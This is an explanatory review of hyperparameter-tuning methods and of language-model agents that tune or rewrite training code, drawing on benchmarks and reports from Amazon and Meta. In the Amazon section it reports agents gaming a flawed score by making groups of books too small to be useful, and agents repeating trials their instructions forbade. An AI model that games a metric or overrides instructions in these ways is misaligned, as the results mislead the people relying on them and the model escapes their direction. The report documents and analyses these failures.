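On Walker2D, PBT had already scored 3,822 after 50 million steps, so the next 950 million added almost nothing. The last column shows the paper's own method, in which four groups of eight agents copy and change settings every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, depending on the group. A slower group can copy weights from a faster one but not its settings, which keeps a learning rate that was lowered too early from spreading.

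Besides low learning rates, repeated copying can make PBT fall behind independent runs, because it leaves a population of near-identical agents. PBT could fall behind even in some tests where the researchers fixed all the settings and only copied weights.

### Population-based training for language models

In November 2026, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues applied population-based training to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*). They trained eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, each on four GPUs for 66 hours. Some copies learn much faster per hour than others, so the method compares them after equal running time instead of equal steps. It replaces a copy only when that copy is far behind the leader. If a copy is slightly behind, the method changes its settings but keeps its weights.

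They tested it starting from settings they had tuned by hand, and from plausible but poor ones with a higher learning rate. The table gives accuracy on test puzzles near the end of training, first averaged over all eight models and then for the model with the best validation score.

| Method | Tuned start | Poor start |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4% / 78.0% | 40.9% / 45.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% / 77.8% | 70.1% / 70.5% |
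| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% / 78.1% | 76.4% / 76.7% |

Starting from poor settings, the method improved results greatly, mostly by copying weights. Starting from tuned settings, it raised the average of the eight models by two points, but a developer who releases only the best one would have gained 0.1. The method therefore protects well against bad settings but, on these puzzles, adds little to good ones. Xu and colleagues report larger gains on their other three benchmarks.

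The population could also change the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are) at evaluation, while the independent runs kept theirs fixed. Part of the advantage of changing settings may therefore come from better sampling rather than better training.

### Optimisers that estimate their own step size

Other methods avoid a population and calculate the step size from the run itself. For a convex loss, theory gives a good step size as

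D / √(‖g₀‖² + ‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_k‖²)

where the g's are the gradients so far and D is the distance from the starting weights x₀ to the solution. The gradients are known but D isn't. D-Adaptation, published in 2023, replaces D with a lower bound that it computes during training. Mishchenko and Defazio (2023), in *Prodigy*, use the estimate

d = sum of η_i · g_i · (x₀ − x_i) / ‖x_now − x₀‖

where η_i is the size of step i. Convexity guarantees that d is never larger than D. Suppose the solution is at 10, training starts at 0 and the slope is always −1. After nine steps of size 1, the numerator is 0 + 1 + … + 8 = 36 and the distance travelled is 9, so d = 4. The optimiser now knows that the solution is at least 4 away and can take larger steps. It keeps the largest estimate so far, so d only grows. According to *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation* (2023), if training converges, d ends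 up no lower than D / (1 + √3), or about 37% of the true distance.

The starting guess for d is tiny, typically 10⁻⁶, and Prodigy is designed to recover from it faster than D-Adaptation. It weights each past gradient by the value of d at the time, so early gradients have little influence. If two gradients both have size 1 and d rises from 0.1 to 1 between them, D-Adaptation's step is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and Prodigy's is 1/√1.01 ≈ 0.995.

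These formulas remove the need to choose a base learning rate, but the user still has to make most other choices. By default, Prodigy still multiplies its steps by a cosine schedule, and the user has to set when that schedule ends.

### Training without a fixed run length

A learning-rate schedule with a fixed end is awkward for developers who may want to stop early or continue with new data. A warmup-stable-decay schedule lets them choose the end during training. After the warm-up, the learning rate stays constant for as long as they like, then falls to zero over roughly the last 10% of the run. If they save the weights from just before the decline, they can later resume training from there.

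*CoPeP* (2026), a benchmark for protein models that train on one dataset after another, spends 100,000 steps on each dataset and lowers the learning rate over the last 10,000. When the next dataset arrives, training resumes from the weights at step 90,000 of the previous round. This discards a tenth of each round's training, so the sixth round starts from 450,000 effective steps. The schedule performed about as well as a cosine schedule, with a perplexity of 5.43 against 5.44.

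Schedule-free training drops the decline altogether and averages the weights instead. It keeps a fast sequence z and an average x, and computes gradients at a point y between them:

y = (1 − β) · z + β · x

z_new = z − γ · g(y)

x_new = running average of all z so far

With β = 0.9, y lies close to the average, x. If z keeps jumping from one side of a valley to the other, x stays near the bottom, much as if the learning rate had declined. The developer always uses x as the model, so training can stop at any time. However, the learning rate γ still needs tuning, as *Taking the Road Less Scheduled with Adaptive Polyak Steps* (2025) notes.

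### One configuration for every task

AlgoPerf is a benchmark and competition that measures how long a training algorithm takes to reach a target score on fixed hardware. The tasks range from speech recognition to predicting the properties of molecules. In its self-tuning track, entrants may adapt only the batch size to each task, and any time an algorithm spends on tuning counts as training time.

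*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that a schedule-free version of AdamW won the self-tuning track of the first competition, which had eight tasks. It was the only entry to beat the organisers' baseline, by about 8%, and it reached seven of the eight targets. The winner of the track that allowed tuning, a version of Shampoo, was about 24% faster on those seven tasks. That figure counts only the fastest of its five trials per task, so achieving it took about five times as many runs.

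Schedule-free AdamW won again in 2026, against 12 other entries on nine tasks, but reached only six targets. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* reports that the runner-up, entered as AdEMAMix, was really a well-tuned AdamW. AdEMAMix's extra average of old gradients was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, while the tasks last between about 8,000 and 113,000.

The same report measured how much speed is lost by using one configuration for every task. The researchers tried 100 configurations of each of several optimisers on all the tasks and scored them by speed. With the best configuration for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW scored 1.51. With one configuration for all tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW scored 0.99. Which optimiser is better therefore depends on whether it will be tuned for each task.

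Step-size estimators have performed poorly when their other settings were not tuned. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) ran D-Adaptation, Prodigy and several similar methods with published default values and no schedule or weight decay. Only one method reached any target, on one task out of eight. On translation, Prodigy's BLEU score was 0.57, against 29.64 for AdamW with a single well-chosen configuration. The researchers then searched 200 configurations of the remaining settings. Prodigy and another method, Mechanic, reached four or five targets after this search, but were no better than AdamW and NAdamW after an equally large one. Not having to search for a learning rate gave no detectable advantage, although it should have left more trials for the other settings. The methods also needed a suitable run length for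 each task.

### Later tests on language models

Semenov and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter language model with small batches and found that Prodigy and schedule-free AdamW beat ordinary AdamW after 1 billion tokens but did worse than it in longer runs. With batches eight times as large, Prodigy did about as well as AdamW, while schedule-free AdamW did worse even in short runs.

*ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) confirms the problem with large batches. In tests on a similar model, the schedule-free method deteriorated sharply at 2 million tokens per batch, while AdamW did so only at 4 million. Defazio, who co-invented schedule-free training, fixed the problem by restoring the momentum that the original version had left out, and also replaced the learning rate with an estimate of the remaining loss divided by the size of the gradient.

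The new schedule-free version did best in long runs. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, it beat AdamW with a linearly declining, grid-searched learning rate on models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. For the 120-million-parameter model, AdamW needed a run 45% longer to reach the same loss. At 100 tokens per parameter, the new version beat AdamW at every model size except the largest, 2 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it was slightly behind AdamW on the larger models. It beat warmup-stable-decay at every size at both 20 and 100 tokens per parameter.

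The long runs still relied on the planned length to set β, which rose gradually from 0.8 to 0.965 over the course of the run. Defazio reports that the method also performed best in long runs with a constant β. The user must still set the warm-up length and weight decay.

### A step size for every weight

The methods described so far use one step size for the whole network. A system that never stops learning may need large steps for weights whose best values keep changing and small steps for weights that are already right. Richard Sutton's 1992 rule, incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), learns a separate step size for each weight while the system runs.

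Consider a linear predictor, whose output is the sum of w_i · x_i over its inputs. Its error is δ = target − output, and the loss is δ²/2. Each weight has a step size α_i = e^(b_i), which is always positive, and moves by

w_i ← w_i + α_i · δ · x_i

The rule for b_i comes from gradient descent on the same loss. Let h_i be the derivative of w_i with respect to b_i. If b_i affects only its own weight, which is an approximation, the chain rule gives

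derivative of δ²/2 with respect to b_i = −δ · x_i · h_i

so b_i should change by κ · δ · x_i · h_i, where κ is the step size of the outer loop. Differentiating the weight update gives the rule for h_i:

h_i ← h_i · (1 − α_i · x_i²) + α_i · δ · x_i

IDBD sets the bracket to zero if it becomes negative. h_i is a fading sum of the weight's recent moves. The step size grows if the current move δ · x_i has the same sign as h_i and shrinks if the signs differ. This is forward-mode differentiation, as in the metagradient methods, but it needs only one extra number per weight.

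For two updates by hand, take a single weight with x = 1, w = 0, h = 0 and α = 0.1. Set κ = 1, which is unusually large but makes the effect visible. The first target is 1:

- The error is 1. Since h is 0, the step size stays at 0.1.
- The weight moves to 0.1, and h becomes 0.1.

The second target is also 1:

- The error is 0.9, so b rises by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and α becomes 0.1 × e^0.09 ≈ 0.109.
- The weight moves to 0.1 + 0.109 × 0.9 ≈ 0.198.

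If the second target had been −1, the error would have been −1.1, b would have fallen by 0.11, and α would have dropped to about 0.090.

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) contrasts IDBD with Adam, which also rescales each weight's steps but without accounting for whether a different step size would lower the loss. In a test where some of the true weights kept flipping sign and the others stayed constant, IDBD learned to keep large steps for the weights that flipped and to shrink them for the rest.

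IDBD overshoots the target in a single update if α · x² exceeds 1, and *Learning to Accelerate by the Methods of Step-size Planning* (2022) stresses that the step sizes must stay below that limit. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that ordinary IDBD settles on the wrong step size if the learner can store only limited information. IDBD also assumes a linear predictor with squared error. *MetaOptimize* (2024) treats IDBD as a special case of a more general method for setting step sizes and other meta-parameters.

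### Tuning a reinforcement learner as it learns

Meta-gradient reinforcement learning applies the same idea to other settings. It often adjusts the discount factor γ, which makes a reward k steps away count γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.8 the agent effectively plans about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps ahead, and at 0.99 about 100.

The agent first updates its weights using the current γ, then measures how well the updated agent does, and differentiates that result back through the update:

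θ′ = θ + α · ∇J_inner(θ, γ)

change γ in the direction of ∂J_outer(θ′) / ∂γ

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tuned γ and a related setting this way on Atari games, within a single training run. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) extended the method to the target the agent learns to predict, a step towards learned rules like DiscoRL. Most of this work differentiates through only one update, according to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), although several updates can work better.

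The outer loop can also change a setting in the wrong direction. In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022), agents started with a discount factor that was too low for a task that rewarded planning ahead. The outer loop lowered it further instead of raising it, because it evaluated the agent using value predictions with the same low discount, which made short-sighted behaviour look better. Using a separate set of value predictions for the outer loop solved the problem.

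### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Better step sizes may not be enough, because a network can get worse at learning anything new. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this happens to standard deep networks. They trained image classifiers on a long sequence of tasks, each with two kinds of picture to tell apart. In one configuration, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model's.

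The decline occurred with many architectures and optimisers, including Adam. Pulling the weights towards zero helped, and so did continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. A poor result after months of continual training may therefore come from this decline rather than from a bad learning rate. Retraining from scratch with the same settings would help a developer tell which is the cause.

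### Retraining, retuning and live tests

Most operators avoid continual learning and retrain at intervals. They usually retrain the weights on a schedule and retune the settings only occasionally. Facebook engineers reported in 2014 that retraining a model of advertisement clicks daily instead of weekly reduced its normalised prediction error by about 1%. Companies publish much less about how often they retune or what they gain from it.

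A drift trigger starts a new search when performance on recent data falls below a threshold. The threshold has to allow for noise. If it is two standard errors below the expected score, chance alone sets off the trigger in about 2.3% of checks, or roughly one false alarm a year with weekly checks and eight with daily checks. Retraining on fresh data with the old settings takes less compute than a new search and may be enough to restore performance, so it can be tried first.

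Before releasing a retuned model, an operator can show it to some users and compare them with the rest. Such a live test measures what the operator cares about, but it needs a lot of traffic. To detect a rise in the click rate from 5% to 5.1% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 750,000 people. Few services could compare hundreds of configurations this way, so live tests are more useful as a last check on one or two that did well on stored data.

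### Late feedback, unstable loops and missing records

Late feedback can mislead both loops. Suppose half of all purchases happen within a day of a click and the rest over the following month. A model trained on yesterday's clicks treats about half of the eventual buyers as people who didn't buy, and an outer loop that scores settings on the same data favours those that predict too few sales. Waiting a month gives correct labels but old data. If the outer loop changes a setting every day, it will make 30 more changes before the first result is complete.

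Loops can also interfere with each other. With weight decay λ and learning rate γ, the ratio of gradient size to weight size in a typical network settles near √(2λ/γ). An optimiser that sets γ from the gradients therefore changes the gradients, which changes γ again, and training can become erratic or diverge. Defazio believes this is the main reason adaptive learning rates have failed over the past decade. He multiplies the weight-decay term by γ² instead of γ, which makes the ratio independent of γ. D-Adaptation and Prodigy can't cycle this way because their distance estimate never decreases. That would be a drawback in a system that runs for years, because an overestimate would never be corrected.

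Simple limits prevent some of the damage. Xu and colleagues give every setting a permitted range, which in one experiment kept the agents' faulty discount factor between 0.9 and 1.0. But limits don't show why a setting changed, and the final values may not explain the model either. When Xu and colleagues combined one population's final settings into a single configuration and trained new models with it, the new models beat the original baseline but not the population. Reproducing the population's result would also require a record of which model copied which, and when.

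An auditor therefore needs a log of every change, with the score that prompted it, the data behind that score and a saved copy of the weights to restore. The log also has to record what the settings did. A list of settings for the AlgoPerf runner-up would have shown AdEMAMix with its slow average switched on, but only by comparing the settings with the length of the runs could an auditor see that the average never took effect.

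## Language-model agents that tune and edit training code

Before TPE or CMA-ES can search, somebody must list the settings that may change and the range for each. A tuning agent doesn't need such a list. It is a language model that proposes settings or edits the training code, runs the experiment and reads the result. It can also use what it learned about machine learning during its own training, such as which learning rates usually work, while a classical method starts with only the permitted ranges.

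### The autoresearch loop

The best-known version is autoresearch, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the score, and stays fixed. The second is the training script of a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it, including the architecture, the optimiser and the batch size. The third holds a person's instructions to the agent. The agent then repeats four steps:

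1. Read the best script so far and the results of earlier experiments.
2. Edit the script.
3. Train for five minutes.
4. Keep the edit if the score improves, and otherwise return to the previous script.

The score is the validation loss in bits per byte, and lower is better:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Loss per token depends on how the vocabulary splits the text, but bits per byte stay comparable when the vocabulary changes. Because training time is fixed, an edit can improve the result by making each training step either more useful or faster, so the best script depends on the GPU.

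### Nine methods on the same script

In March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues used this script to compare tuning agents with classical search. Each method had 24 hours of training time, and the researchers ran every search with three random seeds. Seven methods searched the script's 14 settings. Four were the classical methods random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC (Bayesian optimisation with decision trees as the surrogate). The other three were a language-model agent that proposed one configuration after another and two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate. An eighth method, also an agent, edited the whole script, as in autoresearch. The ninth, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

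The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers then reran the code-editing and Centaur experiments with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6. All methods started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991.

| Method | Best bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
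| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editing, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

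Code editing with Opus 4.6 is better described as tied with TPE. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it still falls short, but the gap is 0.0002, about a tenth of its standard error. With Opus, Centaur leads TPE by 0.0029, a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, that lead is equivalent to about 6% more compute, while TPE's improvement on Karpathy's settings is equivalent to about a third more.

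The weaker agents did clearly worse. Classical methods found a configuration as good as the Qwen agent's edited script in about a quarter of the time. The 24 hours exclude the time the language models took to write their proposals, which favours the agents.

### Memory crashes

To do well, a method had to learn which configurations would run out of memory, and TPE and CMA-ES did this from the scores alone. LLAMBO's original design was given all earlier failures and still crashed in 48% of its trials. The other version, which did not show the language model any failed trials, crashed in 61%, more often than random search.

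The crashes took little time because each was over within 30 seconds. In 24 hours each, random search finished about 250 of its 568 trials and TPE finished about 282 of its 317. Finishing about a tenth fewer runs can't explain why random search did so much worse. The crash rate is more useful as a rough sign of whether a method used its past results. SMAC crashed in 36% of its trials and still did slightly better than CMA-ES. The Qwen agent limited to 14 settings almost never crashed, but only because it stayed close to the starting configuration, and it ended with almost no improvement.

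When agents edited code, crashes were more common with weaker models. Trials ran out of memory 19% of the time with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, 12% with Qwen 27B and 5% with Opus 4.6. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, scripts failed in at least 87% of trials, mostly because of ordinary programming errors.

### Centaur

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. In 30% of trials, the language model receives this proposal along with CMA-ES's mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 results. The model may then replace the proposal, and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates its distribution from every result, including results from the model's replacements.

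A language model can improve a search by revising the settings that CMA-ES proposes. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences and full attention in every layer. The model changed the batch to 64 sequences, since GPUs work best with powers of two, and switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory. The revised settings got the best score in that search up to that point.

It is less clear how often such knowledge helps. In the one search that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model made 32% of the proposals but produced only 25% of the new best scores, so its proposals were slightly less likely to set a record than those of CMA-ES. They may still have helped by moving the distribution from which CMA-ES samples to a better region. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone and 0.0005 with Qwen 27B. A useful control would replace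 the language model's proposals with random changes of a similar size.

Giving the language model more control made the search worse. When Qwen 27B controlled 80% of trials, the score was 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone. When the 0.8-billion-parameter model controlled 10%, Centaur reached 0.9744, nearly as good as with Opus at 30%. Each of these two scores comes from two seeds, and 0.9744 was the best result among the five shares tried, so it is probably somewhat lucky. But it suggests that the share of trials may matter as much as the choice of model.

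### Five trials instead of three hundred

A benchmark from July 2026 seems to point the other way. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, took 30 tasks from published research code, in areas from computer vision to reinforcement learning. Each method started from the same baseline run and then had five trials, with about 10% of the original training budget for each. The score for a task is

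(final result − baseline) / (published result − baseline)

with limits at −1 and 1. If the baseline has an accuracy of 70% and the published model 80%, a final result of 75% scores 0.5 and a final result of 60% scores −1.

| Method | Mean score | Tasks where the final result beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60.0% |
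| Variant of BOHB | 0.018 | 45.6% |
| Random search | −0.034 | 48.9% |
| TPE | −0.113 | 40.0% |

Three differences from the 24-hour comparison probably explain most of the reversal. One is that TPE had more than 300 trials in the first study and five in the second. Optuna's TPE draws its first ten configurations at random by default, so with that default all five trials would be random draws.

The agents also received a description of the task, the training logs and additional measurements, while the classical methods received only configurations and scores. Most of Qwen3-32B's gain depended on responding to results rather than on knowledge from pretraining alone. Its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052 when Huai and colleagues hid the results of the five trials from it.

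The scoring rule matters too, because AgentHPOBench counts the last trial instead of the best one. A normal user of TPE would keep the best configuration, or the baseline if nothing beat it. No method scored that way could fall below zero. Random search's final trial beat the baseline in 48.9% of cases. If every trial had this chance independently, at least one of five would beat the baseline about 97% of the time. The true figure is lower because some tasks are harder than others, but the last-trial rule still penalises methods that keep exploring until the end, whereas an agent can stay close to its best configuration on the last trial.

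The two tables aren't directly comparable, because Ferreira and colleagues measured the best configuration after hundreds of short runs, while Huai and colleagues measured the state of a search after five trials. Nobody ran TPE and the agents on AgentHPOBench for 300 trials, or scored the five-trial searches by their best results. The commercial models also had only one run each, and their advantage varied by subject. On the four language-model tasks, Sonnet scored 0.120 and TPE scored −0.219, but TPE was slightly ahead on the three natural language processing tasks.

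In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) studied whether training on synthetic data before ordinary text helps a language model. They built a tuning tool called LLMTuna, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes each configuration, and compared it with TPE on one of their set-ups. LLMTuna reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while TPE's best result in 30 trials was 0.9808, on the 22nd. Both methods started from the same configuration and were scored on their best trial.

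But LLMTuna's prompt contained a summary of the training code and named the three settings that matter most, so some of the advantage came from the researchers' knowledge. The comparison also used only one search per method. Stern and colleagues did not run an LLMTuna search for their largest model, which had 881 million parameters. They extrapolated a learning rate from smaller models and tried three more based on published scaling laws.

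### A good default or a good adviser

Some of the improvement credited to language models comes from the configuration they start with. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, using eight small tabular datasets with five seeds each. Claude Haiku chose among standard classifiers, such as random forests, and proposed their settings. As in earlier systems of this kind, the first configuration was a hard-coded default. The table gives average cross-validation accuracy.

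| Method | 1 evaluation | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model adviser | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |
| Random search | 83.7% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |

The adviser started from the default settings and led random search by five points after one evaluation, before any call to the language model. The language model's proposals then added 0.40 points in cross-validation but no improvement on the held-out test data. When random search also started from the default settings, the adviser led by 0.20 points after two evaluations and trailed by 0.37 after twelve.

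Much of the difference on test data came from a single dataset, where random search found a configuration about nine points better than the adviser's. The adviser kept proposing sensible variations on the default and never left that region in 40 evaluations. The Qwen agent limited to 14 settings behaved similarly.

The default can't explain every result, though, because Ferreira and colleagues, Huai and colleagues, and Stern and colleagues all gave classical methods the same starting point as the agents. The study's tabular problems were also easy, with most methods scoring within a point of each other, and its agents had no code or training logs to read. The study is good reason to distrust comparisons in which only the language model starts from a sensible default, but it is weaker evidence about agents that tune a neural network with access to its code.

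### Agents that steer a Bayesian optimiser

Centaur calls its language model on a random 30% of trials. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in charge instead. Its system, Sara, can request proposals from a Gaussian-process optimiser, check the predicted score and uncertainty of its own ideas, narrow the search ranges, and accept or override the optimiser's suggestions. If a user changes the goal partway through, for example from finding the lowest loss under a compute limit to mapping the whole trade-off between loss and compute, Sara can redefine the problem and keep all the earlier results.

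The researchers tested it on three neural-network tuning tasks from the LCBench collection. The table gives the median gap, over ten seeds, to the best known result, so lower is better. Ax is Meta's standard Bayesian optimiser.

| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-random search | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Ax | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
| LLAMBO | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Centaur | 2.78 | 9.36 | 15.57 |
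| Sara, Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Sara, GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 2.42 |

Centaur, the best method in the autoresearch comparison, did about as badly here as quasi-random search. Brunzema and colleagues suspect that its initial CMA-ES trials and fixed schedule keep it from using the language model early enough. That would fit Loshchilov and Hutter's rough guide that CMA-ES needs many trials per setting. But Sara's developers ran this test, so an independent comparison of the two hybrids would be more convincing.

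Sara outperformed Ax mostly early on, and only when it had a written description of the task. Without the description, it improved at about the same rate as Ax. On artificial problems with 12 or 16 settings, the same agent did worse without the Gaussian process, which suggests that numerical search is still useful even with a strong model. Some well-known test problems were too easy for the agent because it recognized them from the pattern of results, even though the researchers had renamed the settings and moved the solution.

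### Newer models

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark uses Karpathy's training data but replaces the single score with nine targets, such as the smallest model or the shortest training time. A script qualifies if its model stays below 1.05 bits per byte and it meets limits on other resources. Each search had up to 100 experiments, each with at most ten minutes of training. The researchers compared six ways of organising an agent's work and, for Opus 5, also included TPE. The table gives the Opus 5 results for five of the nine targets.

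| Target (lower is better) | Starting script | TPE | Sequential search | Best agent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Training tokens needed (millions) | 399 | 388 | 152 | 152 |
| Training time needed (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 210 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Time to generate text (milliseconds) | 465 | 231 | 99 | 50 |

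TPE came last on all nine targets. It could only change preset hyperparameters, while the agents could rewrite the model. For example, agents reduced the number of parameters by reusing the same block of weights at several depths, which TPE could not have done with any of its settings. The result therefore shows the value of a larger search space, but not whether Opus 5 would beat TPE at choosing a learning rate.

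Sequential search, which is close to Karpathy's original loop, keeps one script and tries one change at a time. It ranked second of the six agent systems with both models, ahead of several more elaborate systems that use teams of agents or trees of hypotheses. The other systems' rankings shifted more between models. One that coordinates several agents came first with Opus 5 but did poorly with GPT-6 Astra, where it used only about 30 of its 100 experiments on average.

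Some of the discoveries also worked outside the short searches. Chen and colleagues used them in a new search for lower loss and trained the resulting model for an hour. It reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for a reference model of almost the same size. With the usual scaling exponent of 0.05, that improvement is equivalent to using nearly 50% more compute.

No study here repeats the 24-hour comparison with these newer models. Opus 4.6 already tied with TPE, so a stronger model might well win, but the test would also need to include a newer Centaur and count the language model's own computation.

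### Twelve weeks at Amazon

A failed idea wastes very little when each run takes five minutes on one GPU. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team used the same loop on two parts of its book recommendations. The team ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks.

The larger system turns each book into a list of 128 numbers, so that books with similar lists can serve as recommendations for each other. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books closest to an earlier purchase. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The hand-tuned baseline, which took four weeks of engineering, scored 3.79%.

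| Set-up | Best Recall@6 | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| One agent, changing settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| One agent, rewriting the whole script | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| With a second model that repairs each script | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| With a third model that redirects the search | 6.90% | 1.82× |

The 1.82-fold gain was measured on the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average over those dates was 6.18%, a 1.63-fold gain, which is a better estimate of what to expect.

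The agent never beat the engineers by tuning settings and architecture. Its gains came from changes to the method, such as fine-tuning the text model and describing each book by the purchases around it. In an experiment on a different question, the agent found that 83% of books were missing from the index because they had no purchase data. Without being asked, it added a way to place them using only their text.

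The repairs mattered because mistakes took hours to discover. On its first use, the second model corrected 14 faults in one script, including one that would have made an eight-GPU job run on a single GPU. The third model ran only when five experiments in a row had brought little improvement. Its most useful advice was that the problem was in the input data, not the model being trained, and Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments.

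The set-ups in the table were run one after another, so the later ones also benefited from everything the earlier ones had found. The agents worked for about ten weeks and the engineers for four, and there was no comparison with engineers given the same time or with a classical search given the same compute. All the scores come from stored data, and pilots with real customers had only begun. The team's estimate that the agents saved eight weeks of engineering is weak evidence, because it includes the time equivalent of failed and repeated experiments.

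### Five ways the loop failed

The second Amazon system gives each book a short sequence of codes, so that similar books share their first codes. Its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU and cost about 1/760 as much as those of the larger system. Even so, the two systems shared four problems. The fifth, metric fixation, appeared only in the second, which had to balance several goals.

| Problem | Example |
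|---|---|
| Fragile infrastructure | 11 experiments in a row exceeded the evaluator's time limit |
| Forgetting | agents tried 100 passes over the data at least six times, although their instructions said it caused overfitting |
| Stagnation | five experiments in a row changed the main score by at most 0.008 |
| Ignoring compute | ten experiments went to an extra loss term that hardly helped |
| Metric fixation | agents raised the main score by making groups of books too small to be useful |

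Surprisingly, agents can forget earlier results even though they can read their own notes. The team's instructions told them not to repeat earlier trials, but agents argued that the circumstances had changed and tried again. Classical methods don't have this problem because they keep every result in the data they use to choose the next trial.

Metric fixation is harder to prevent. The main score was the average similarity of books within a group, at three levels of the hierarchy:

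score = 0.5 · L₁ + 0.3 · L₂ + 0.2 · L₃

where L₁ is the similarity within the broadest groups and L₃ within the narrowest. Agents found that more codes made smaller groups, and that smaller groups were more similar inside. The score went up, but many groups at the lower levels ended up with a single book, which makes them useless for browsing.

The agents optimised exactly what the team had asked for, without tampering with the evaluation code, which they could not edit. The team responded by restricting the number of levels and adding targets for genre and group size. In 15 searches with more than 150 experiments, no configuration met all three targets. That result was useful because it led the researchers to stop tuning and solve the problem with a separate step after the model.

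Any search can exploit a flawed score, as RegMix did when it chose a data mixture with no code or mathematics in it. An agent that can rewrite the model has more ways to do this than a method that can only change 14 numbers. Chandran and colleagues rely on people to check the results between searches and consider the problem unsolved.

### Running experiments at Meta

At Meta, a single training run for a recommendation model can take days, so an agent that tries one idea at a time would be very slow. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests several ideas in parallel on different servers. Ordinary programs, rather than a language model, keep the record of every experiment, because one wrong entry could ruin a days-long run. The agents also write a playbook for each model, with working commands, past errors and their solutions.

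The researchers counted the steps spent on operational repairs, such as restarting a failed job, in 31 experiments on one model. The average fell from 4.0 steps per experiment to 1.3 as the playbook grew. Then the team changed the baseline model, and five experiments in a row needed repairs. After the agents recorded the new problems, the average fell to 0.5. This is decent evidence that written notes can prevent repeated errors, but also that they go out of date when the system changes. Six improvements that had worked on the old baseline also failed on the new one.

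Li and colleagues report that a researcher's hands-on time per idea fell from hours or days to minutes. Their evaluation measures the researcher's attention and the agent's reliability, not the quality of the resulting models, and they don't claim faster training. A reliable agent can still run experiments on weak ideas, so the team normally has a person choose the ideas and review the code. They prefer full autonomy only for low-risk changes with a mature playbook.

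### What frontier laboratories report

The largest AI companies have stronger models and far more compute, but publish few comparable experiments on automating their own training research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to the Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

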